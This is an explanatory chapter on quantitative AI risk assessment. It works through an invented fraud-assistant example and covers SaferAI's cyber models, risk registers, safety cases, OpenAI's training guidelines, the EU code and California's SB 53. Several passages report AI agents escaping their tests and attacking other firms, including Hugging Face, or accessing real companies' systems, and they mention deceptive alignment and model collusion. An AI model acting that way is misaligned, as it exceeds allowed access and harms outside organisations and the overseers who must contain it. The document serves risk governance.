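Ziosi and colleagues describe how analysts in nuclear power use both trees together. A bow-tie diagram puts a simpler version of the two on one page. The knot in the middle is the moment the company loses control, such as when a gang starts its calls. The causes fan out to the left and the consequences to the right, and analysts mark the safeguards on the lines connecting them to the knot. In the fraud example, vetting would be on the left, and monitoring and the banks' own checks would be on the right.

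Someone looking at the whole diagram might notice that the same ten employees vet new customers and review the flags from monitoring. Both safeguards could therefore weaken at once in the weeks before Christmas, when orders surge. The event tree can account for this because its fourth estimate is the chance that monitoring fails against a gang that has already passed the vetting. That chance may be much higher than for an average fraudster, partly because the gang may have got through in a busy week and partly because gangs that beat the vetting tend to be good at hiding. If the analysts used the average failure rate instead, they would underestimate the risk.

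### Where the 80% target comes from

The first three estimates multiply to 0.04, a 4% yearly chance that the company faces an effective campaign. To keep the total risk within 1%, monitoring must stop at least 75% of such campaigns, since missing 25% gives 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. A target of 80% lowers the risk to 0.8% and leaves a small margin.

The company can now put its test results into the model. When monitoring stopped 70% of the mock campaigns, the estimated risk was 1.2%. The later result of 82% seems to lower the estimate to about 0.7%, but with resellers included, monitoring stopped only about 64%, which raises the estimate to 1.4%.

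The target depends on the other estimates, and the third is the shakiest because nobody has seen criminals use this assistant. If monitoring stops 80% of campaigns, the result changes like this:

| Chance that the assistant makes the campaign effective | Yearly risk | Within the 1% tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | Just |
| 0.4 | 1.6% | No |
| 0.6 | 2.4% | No |

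At 0.6, monitoring would have to stop about 92% of campaigns.

The chain also assumes a single attempt. If five gangs each tried once and their chances were independent, the yearly risk would be about 7.7% even with the 80% target. The chain also describes only one scenario, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier AI risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios. If a second kind of fraud added another 0.5%, the company would exceed its tolerance even though each scenario alone was within it.

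### Asking experts for the numbers

Some of these estimates can come from records, such as those showing how often forged documents have fooled the company. For the rest, the company has to ask people who know about fraud. One structured way to do this is the Delphi method, in which experts make their estimates separately, see one another's figures and reasons, and then estimate again. Working separately at first keeps a senior or talkative expert from swaying the others.

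Suppose seven specialists estimate the third figure and their answers range from 0.1 to 0.6. In the discussion, they learn that the one who said 0.6 was imagining calls in the cloned voice of a victim's grandchild, which the others hadn't considered. Because they were answering different questions, it is more useful for the company to ask about cloned voices separately than to average the seven numbers.

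The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes. But nuclear engineers also have known failure rates for pumps and valves, while little comparable data exists for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this shortage as a problem for checking risk models against reality. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks limits how high the risk can plausibly have been.

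### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on AI misuse comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the frameworks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of cyberattacks, from an amateur's email scam to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four factors:

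expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors avoid the single-attempt problem in the fraud company's chain. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods, and multiplied the steps' conditional probabilities.

The team first used police, industry and government data to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 problems based on real software flaws that companies paid people to find. A company could then use its own model's test results to estimate the risk.

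For one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the team used a version of the Delphi method. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. For each factor and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels, each expert could face 50 sets of estimates, and the process took weeks or months.

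A computer then combined the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times with different experts. The result was a spread of possible losses instead of a single number.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure one third of the starting value for a world without useful AI, and may have overlooked that value. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose estimates are far from everyone else's should give wider ranges, and some did, but others hardly adjusted theirs.

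The process was too slow to repeat for all nine risk models, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts for the other eight. On the ransomware model, which both groups assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If Claude's estimates were similarly low for the other eight models, those models may understate the danger.

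In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason was Claude's assessment that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Another was that Claude's ranges were narrower than those in the original data, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. This second reason is a flaw in the method, not an effect of AI. In the models, AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

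The largest increase was in the scenario closest to the fraud example, in which an amateur with at most $1,000 gets into a firm's email and changes the bank details on a genuine invoice. Claude reasoned, sensibly, that AI can write personalised emails and research their targets. But neither set of test problems measures persuasion, so the team had to assume that skill at hacking puzzles is some indication of skill at deceiving people. Murray and colleagues list the lack of social engineering tests as a limitation of their work.

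The fraud company couldn't use these risk models to set its monitoring target, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. The team left out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around those on leading AI models, but it suggests adding a factor for safeguards later. The risk models also estimate the average loss, while the company's tolerance limits the chance of a very large loss. An average of $20 million a year could mean a steady $20 million or a 2% chance of $1 billion, and only the second would exceed the company's tolerance.

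Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers but think the comparisons can help set priorities, which seems right. The AI in their "current" setting is more than a year old. OpenAI's Astra has since scored 100% on a different test of hacking skill, so the setting where the AI can solve every test problem may now be more relevant.

### Rough answers to more questions

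In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) cover many risks roughly instead of a few in detail. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear and aerospace practice of tracing how accidents could unfold and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. In aviation, it supports requirements as strict as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a figure by combining the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, but nobody can divide a modern AI model into such parts.

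Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place each risk in a broad band, such as one whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit, and to record their evidence and assumptions. Assessors trace each risk along a path with six elements. For the fraud company, the path would start with a characteristic of the system (fluent speech) that creates a hazard (convincing impersonation). It would continue through intermediate steps, such as getting past the vetting, to a weakness in society (banks that release large transfers immediately) and finally to the area of life harmed (people's savings).

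The sixth element describes how harm grows or spreads along the path. One mechanism is accrual, in which small harms add up to a large one, as in fraud. Assessors trace the path forward with tools such as event trees and backward with tools such as fault trees, because they may find a route from one end that they missed from the other.

Broad bands avoid false precision, but they are too coarse for close decisions. If one band ran from 0.1% to 1% and the next from 1% to 10%, the fraud company's range of 0.4% to 2.4% would fall partly in each. The method would be more useful for choosing which of fifty scenarios to model in detail.

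### Exploring several futures

A risk model estimates how likely one chain of events is under stated conditions. Scenario analysis, in the broader sense that planners use, examines how those conditions might change. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as extending current trends for the near future and imagining credible alternatives for the more distant future. Planners look for a choice that would turn out acceptably in most of these futures, without needing to know which is most likely.

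The company in the fraud example could compare releasing the assistant with and without its voice function. Suppose removing the function halves the chance that a campaign is effective, and monitoring stops 80% of campaigns either way.

| Future | Yearly risk with voice | Yearly risk without voice |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay as they are | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Fraud gangs multiply, and the chance that one tries rises to 0.9 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
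| Banks hold large transfers for a day, which halves the chance of an effective campaign | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Without the voice function, the company stays within its tolerance in all three futures. It could release that version first and add the voice function if banks start to hold transfers. But the result depends on which futures the planners considered. If five gangs tried in the same year and nothing else changed, the risk would be about 4% even without the voice function.

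Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a more elaborate version of scenario analysis called robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. According to Ziosi and colleagues, this method remains largely untested for frontier AI.

### Whether the numbers inform or mislead

The 0.8% figure is the product of four guesses, though it looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Doubling all four guesses would raise the estimate to 12.8%, and halving them would lower it to 0.05%. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how wide the range is.

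People can also adjust the guesses to get the answer they want. When monitoring stopped only 70% of mock campaigns, the risk was 1.2% and the release should have waited. If someone in sales had persuaded the analysts to lower the third estimate from 0.2 to 0.15, a figure nobody could have proved wrong, the risk would have been 0.9% and the release could have gone ahead.

The best reply is that a vague threshold depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. If the company had no risk model, its managers might simply call the monitoring "adequate" when it stopped half of all campaigns. If they would accept at most a 1% risk, they would have to believe that the chance of facing an effective campaign was no more than 2%, half the analysts' estimate. They might have good reasons for believing this, but without a written number nobody would know to ask for them. Stelling and colleagues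 point out that a company's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance even if the company never states one.

This is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but the total may still be wrong. Some conclusions hold even if it is. For example, halving the share of gangs that get past the vetting halves the risk if the other three figures stay the same, whatever they are. The company can therefore compare the costs of better vetting and better monitoring without knowing how many gangs will try.

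For the release decision, the company should settle its estimates before it sees the test results. It should give the committee the full range of risk, from 0.4% to 2.4%, and say which estimate causes the spread. The committee could then require monitoring that stops 92% of campaigns, or fund better trials of how persuasive the assistant is. If the trials narrowed the third estimate to between 0.15 and 0.25, the 80% monitoring target would keep the risk at or below 1% across that range.

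## Risk registers and safety cases

The fraud company's analysts have estimated a yearly risk of 0.8%, but the committee deciding on the release also needs to know who is handling that risk and whether anything has changed since the estimate. Companies in many industries keep this information in a risk register, an up-to-date record of each risk they have identified. A register can also supply much of the material for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The details of the fraud example are again invented.

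### What a register holds

A safety framework sets general rules and might change a few times a year, whereas a risk register describes particular risks and staff may update it several times a week.

| Field | What staff write there | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Who could cause the harm, how, and how bad it would be | Nobody can estimate or prevent "fraud" in general |
| Source | The test, workshop or incident that revealed the risk | Other people can check the original evidence |
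| Owner | One named person | Otherwise each department may assume that another is dealing with it |
| Estimate and range | The likelihood of a given harm without the main safeguard | Readers can see how much depends on that safeguard |
| Indicator and threshold | A measurement, and the level that calls for action | Staff can notice a change without redoing the whole estimate |
| Safeguard and evidence | The measure that reduces the risk, and the test of whether it works | Staff might otherwise mistake a planned safeguard for a working one |
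| Residual risk | The risk that remains, with its range | The company can compare it with its tolerance |
| Review date | When the owner must look at the entry again | Old estimates otherwise stay in force by default |
| Early review | An event that brings the review forward | The danger can change long before the review date |

The company should also list the risks it has excluded, with its reasons, the name of whoever decided, and what would make it reconsider.

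An owner may need to keep reducing a residual risk that is already within tolerance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, owners can stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the fraud company could cheaply lower its risk from 0.8% to 0.6% by transcribing whole calls instead of only the first two minutes, it should do so, even though its tolerance is 1%.

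### Three entries for the fraud company

The company's improved monitoring stopped 82% of mock fraud campaigns, but the testers ran all of them from direct accounts. The HAZOP, a step-by-step study of how reviewers suspend accounts, had also shown that scammers could hide among a reseller's customers, a route these tests did not cover. Each column in the table shows one entry in the register.

| Field | Main scenario | Reseller route | Excluded: lone amateurs |
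|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A gang gets past the company's checks, and the assistant persuades people to hand over more than $1 billion | A gang does the same through a reseller, whose customers all share one account | One person with a stolen credit card runs small scams |
| Source | Analysts' risk model | HAZOP | Public risk taxonomy |
| Owner | Head of product | Head of sales | Chief risk officer, who approved the exclusion |
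| Estimate without monitoring | 4% a year (range 2% to 12%) | Not yet estimated | None; losses would fall far short of $1 billion |
| Indicator and threshold | Mock campaigns stopped in time: at least 80% | Resellers that attach a code to each customer: all of them | Amateur accounts suspended: no more than 500 a month |
| Safeguard and evidence | Monitoring, which stopped 82% of campaigns from direct accounts | Customer codes, which resellers have not started using | Checks on new customers, which catch most stolen cards |
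| Residual risk | 0.8% (range 0.4% to 2.4%) if monitoring stops 80% of campaigns | Unknown | Judged negligible |
| Review date | In three months | In two weeks | In a year |
| Early review | The assistant gains a new function | Any report of a scam through a reseller | Suspensions pass 500 a month, or the company relaxes its checks |

The first two entries overlap. The 0.8% already includes gangs that get in through a reseller, but it assumes monitoring will stop 80% of their campaigns too, which nobody has tested. The analysts' rough figure of 1.4% allowed for weaker monitoring of resellers, but it relied on guesses about how many gangs would use them and how many campaigns would get through. The analysts therefore leave the estimate blank until they have run mock campaigns through a reseller.

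Leaving an estimate blank is honest but risky, because a spreadsheet that adds up the column will count the blank as zero and show the company within its tolerance. The company could avoid this by treating any risk without an estimate as too high until somebody shows otherwise. It could then release the assistant to direct customers, whose accounts the tests covered, and make resellers wait.

Many small scams can add up to a large loss, so the chief risk officer would have to reconsider excluding lone amateurs if reviewers were suspending more than 500 of their accounts a month.

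### From a tester's finding to a decision

During open-ended red teaming, a debt adviser found that the assistant would write persuasive scripts for cheating people who had already lost money to a scam. Once a second tester has repeated the result, an analyst opens an entry in the risk register, even if it contains only the scenario and its source. The analyst should not need permission from the head of product, who might prefer to leave the risk out.

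The head of product has a week to accept ownership or explain in writing who should have it instead. Meanwhile, the analysts estimate that fraud against past victims adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. That is within the 1% tolerance alone, but it brings the total to about 1.3%. Under the company's rules, the head of product can accept a risk only while the total stays within tolerance, so the chief risk officer takes the entry to the management risk committee. The committee can pay for better monitoring, remove a function or delay the release. If it wants to go ahead at 1.3%, it must ask the board to raise the tolerance. An analyst then records the decision, who made it and why, and tells the debt adviser what happened.

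Executives can also receive a warning without acting on it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees e-mailed top executives about inadequate security months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

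A warning in a register is harder to ignore than one in an e-mail. Under a rule like the fraud company's, the executives could still have disagreed with the warning, but they would have had to record that they were accepting the risk in order to meet a release date, and the board's safety committee could have read the entry.

### Stale entries and owners without authority

A register can look complete long after it has stopped being accurate. Suppose that a month after the last review, the fraud company lets the assistant make payments. The main entry still gives a risk of 0.8%, but that figure applies to the earlier, less dangerous version of the product. The entry calls for an early review when the assistant gains a new function, but this works only if somebody notices that the change requires one. The company could require the risk owner's signature before engineers switch on any new function,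 and send the board a list of overdue reviews.

Another common weakness is assigning a risk to someone who lacks the authority to control it. The head of sales owns the reseller route and can ask resellers to attach customer codes, but this weakness arises if only the chief executive can suspend a large reseller that refuses. Feakins and colleagues describe the risk owner as the person who decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. By that standard, the chief executive should either own the reseller route or give the head of sales the power to suspend resellers.

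### How a risk matrix can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations rank the risks in their registers with a risk matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and severity. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the fraud company rates yearly chances below 50% and losses below $500 million as low. Two low ratings make a low risk, one low and one high make a medium risk, and two high ratings make a high risk.

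| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected loss | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams | 45% | $450 million | About $200 million | Low |
| Investment scam | 10% | $600 million | $60 million | Medium |

The matrix ranks the investment scam higher, although the expected loss from romance scams is more than three times as large. The company might have a good reason to deal with the rarer, larger loss first, but this ranking depends only on where someone set the boundaries between the matrix's categories.

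Cox found that when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* notes that this pattern is common in terrorism assessments. It probably holds for AI misuse too, since small scams are far more frequent than billion-dollar ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix reverses the ranking of two fuel leaks.

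Matrices also lose detail. According to Cox, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. In the fraud company's matrix, yearly chances of 0.8% and 1.4% both count as low, although only the first is within the company's tolerance. Two people can also give the same risk opposite ratings, because the categories require judgement. Cox still recommends using matrices, but with caution. Like the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, a matrix is better suited to choosing which risks to study first than to deciding whether to release a model.

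### What companies publish

Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with several features of a risk register. According to the document, the company has a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards", compiled from consultations, market data and public databases of AI incidents. Nvidia links the hazards to the assets they affect, so that engineers can look up the ones relevant to their product. It requires a new assessment if, for example, a component changes significantly or a hazard occurs often. The document does not list the repository's contents.

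It does include a template for recording a risk, with the example of a user who prompts a model to produce disinformation. The risk score falls from 49 to 5 after engineers add a filter for toxic prompts, a request rate limit, and a hidden watermark. The template shows which part of the risk each safeguard should reduce, but it has no column for an owner, a review date, or evidence that the safeguards work.

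The scores are also hard to interpret. Nvidia multiplies three numbers: a frequency rating from 1 to 4, the sum of two severity ratings, and the sum of two ratings for how easily people can detect or predict the hazard. Each of these four severity and detection ratings is 0.5, 1 or 2. Scores can range from 1 to 64, but 49 is impossible, and the nearest possible score is 48. These three safeguards could lower a score from 48 to 5 only if the filter reduced the frequency to its lowest level. The 49 may only be a placeholder, but a real entry would need evidence for such a large reduction.

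A more serious problem is that Nvidia's two severity ratings measure how long a harm lasts and how quickly it begins. Neither counts the people harmed or the money lost, so a scam with one victim could get the same severity score as one with 50,000. Simkin and colleagues say comparisons between risks matter more than the exact scores, but these comparisons will be misleading if severity leaves out the scale of the harm.

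In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour it had observed in its models over the previous six months. These reports differ from a risk register, which also covers harms that have not occurred yet.

A company could publish much of its register without helping attackers. For each entry, it could give a short description of the risk, the owner's job title, the range of the residual risk and the date of the last review. It could also publish the number of overdue reviews and missing estimates, which would be informative to the public but of little use to criminals. The fraud company should keep secret how its monitoring detects scams and which languages it handles badly, and should publish details of the reseller gap only after closing it. Since the company would decide what was too sensitive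 to publish, an outside reviewer should compare the public version with the full one.

### How a safety case uses the register

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in a particular setting. The company has to start by assuming the system is unsafe and show otherwise. Someone other than its writers reviews the case before decision-makers rely on it.

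Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts, which the fraud company might fill in like this:

- Scope: the assistant, with its voice and web functions, as sold to direct customers and resellers over the next six months.
- Objective: the yearly chance of fraud losses above $1 billion is no more than 1%.
- Argument: the register includes every important way this could happen, the company has a working safeguard for each, and the residual risks add up to no more than 1%.
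- Evidence: the results of the mock campaigns, records of the search for hazards, and reports from outside testers.

Much of the safety case comes from the register, so mistakes in the register carry over. Suppose the company had never done the HAZOP, so the register had no entry for resellers. The safety case would cite monitoring that stopped 82% of mock campaigns and a residual risk of about 0.7%. Every listed risk would have an owner and a safeguard that had passed its test. But the assistant could still be too dangerous to release, because dealing with every listed risk makes a system safe only if the list includes all the important ones.

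Nobody can prove that a list of risks is complete, so the company has to argue that its search was good enough. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a report on risk identification that covers the method, the taxonomy and outside verification. The fraud company's report would also list the people who took part in the search and the risks they excluded.

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The fraud company can't use that argument because its assistant already matches trained human scammers, so it has to show that its safeguards work, which is harder. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with Astra, which it judged to have Critical ability in cyberattacks.

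There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at York, argue that people writing AI safety cases have borrowed the term from older industries but neglected much of the practice. Engineers traditionally begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, and the argument is often that the model is safe because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are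 only part of the evidence.

They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. For instance, it is unclear whether a model pursuing the wrong goal counts as a hazard straight away or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A company that waits until then may miss the chance to fix the problem while it is small. Feakins and colleagues warn that without proper risk management, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision.

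Their criticism is convincing, but their own example has a similar gap. To argue that a frontier model will not have a catastrophic impact, they examine two dangers: help with CBRN weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The example is only an illustration, but a reader could accept every step of the argument and still worry about a large cyberattack.

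Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers are well placed to keep hazard logs, which track the hazards an organisation must deal with, because developers already publish test results and system cards (reports on individual models). This seems too generous, because a system card describes a model around the time of its release, whereas a hazard log has to follow each hazard from one model to the next and record who is working on it.

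### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly address these criticisms, because they apply during training, before anyone decides on a release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of the guidelines, describes the main steps:

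1. The training team writes a case covering how it discourages misbehaviour in training, how it isolates the model and how it monitors the run.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
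4. The run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.
5. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The leaders in charge of a run are held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI has therefore included several features of a good register: owners with authority, someone to challenge them, and events that force an early review. The individual vetoes carry more power than the Safety Advisory Group has, since OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group.

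The guidelines help less with hazards that nobody has listed. The three subjects in the first step all concern how a model behaves during training and how the company contains it. Whoever writes the dissent report might notice a missing hazard, but a systematic search would make that more likely. The requirement also applies to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Feakins and colleagues object to separating the stages of development in this way, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

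A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their firing has made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but the dismissals may make other staff more cautious whatever the reason for them.

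David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before quitting, also blames the company's culture more than its rules. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to be careful enough. The company says it continues to improve safety and security. It could support that claim by publishing how many dissent reports its staff have written and how many changed or stopped a training run.

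## What the law now requires of the frameworks

OpenAI can rewrite its own training guidelines, but two laws now limit what companies can decide for themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU gives companies fairly detailed instructions on finding risks, setting thresholds and dividing responsibility. California leaves most of this to the companies but can fine them for breaking their own rules.

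### How the EU tells companies to look for risks

The AI Act states the duty in general terms, and a code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 describes one way to meet it. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most capable models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

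Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must work through these steps:

1. It lists risks that could come from the model under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It has to consider evidence from outside the company, as well as incidents and near misses involving similar models.
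2. It analyses each risk, including how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and where it could come from. The chapter lists 37 possible sources: 14 abilities, 10 tendencies, and 13 features of a model's configuration or surroundings.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced abilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
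4. It adds four risks that every signatory must cover: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
5. It writes risk scenarios for every risk on the final list.

This is much closer to a systematic search than anything SaferAI found in the twelve voluntary frameworks, none of which scored above 10% on looking for new risk domains. The 37 sources include models "colluding" with other models, a kind of hazard that OpenAI's published categories didn't cover before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The chapter also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so companies can't test only for dangers they already expect.

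The chapter's search requirements are weaker on recording excluded risks. A company must describe its identification process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and keep track of its key decisions. But the chapter doesn't explicitly require a reason for each risk left out. It also requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail. A company could write one paragraph about cyberattacks and call that appropriate, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to object.

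The company with the fraud-capable assistant would probably have to include fraud. Harmful manipulation covers deceiving large populations through personalised persuasion, and a scam with 50,000 victims fits that description quite well. Even if the company read that category more narrowly, it would have to consider economic security in the first step, because the chapter lists economic security as an example.

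### Thresholds and responsibility in the EU code

For each of the four compulsory risks, a company must define at least one measurable level of capability that its model has not yet reached. It must explain why its thresholds keep the risk acceptable and add a safety margin in case tests miss an ability or a safeguard fails. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level any of them has reached so far. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem. The chapter makes no exception here for a company whose rivals are less careful.

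The company still decides which risks are acceptable. It has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", or a cell in a risk matrix. Either can make it hard to tell whether a risk is within tolerance. A company could therefore comply without stating a numerical tolerance, though it would have to defend its reasoning to the AI Office in a report that is unredacted except where national security law requires redactions.

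The code is more specific about responsibility, and its four roles closely match the three lines model with a board above them:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person must not also run research or products.
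- A head of audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the system is adequate.

Most of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero for having an executive risk officer, so this would be a change for them. However, the list is a safe harbour, which means a company that follows it is presumed to comply, but can also comply by dividing the work differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code to improve AI safety meaningfully if enough companies adopt it.

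### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies can be fined for breaking the AI Act even if they refuse to sign the code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in dealings with the office, had found it very cooperative until then. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de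 sécurité*.

The Commission took a harder tone after the summer's incidents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. So far, only questions and warnings have become public, and no penalties.

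*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also describes legal experts questioning how far the EU's powers extend, after Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a test. One likely difficulty is that the duties may not apply before a model is released. The code commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including development, but its drafters describe the duties as applying to companies with models on the EU market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. If the duties depend on a model being on the EU market, the EU's rules would be weakest at the stage when the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

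The EU also has few people to check the companies' work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. Much of the code depends on what is "appropriate", so somebody has to read each company's search for risks closely enough to judge whether it was appropriate.

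### What California requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company.

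None of the ten is a search for risks. The law itself defines catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
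- escape the control of its developer or user.

The fraud company could probably leave its main scenario out of its framework, even though theft includes theft by deception and the scenario's hypothetical losses exceed $1 billion. A gang of twenty people directs the assistant, so there is arguably human oversight, and a court might treat the 50,000 separate scams as more than one incident. If the assistant ran the whole scheme by itself, there would be no human oversight, but the scams might still count as more than one incident.

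The law also requires little on thresholds and responsibility. A company must describe how it defines its thresholds, but they don't have to be measurable. It must have "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't mention a risk officer or an internal auditor. California's law is stricter about changes. A company that materially alters its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, so it could no longer quietly soften a commitment as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025.

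SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly than the EU code does. Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to an analysis for the state legislature, late amendments removed the assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

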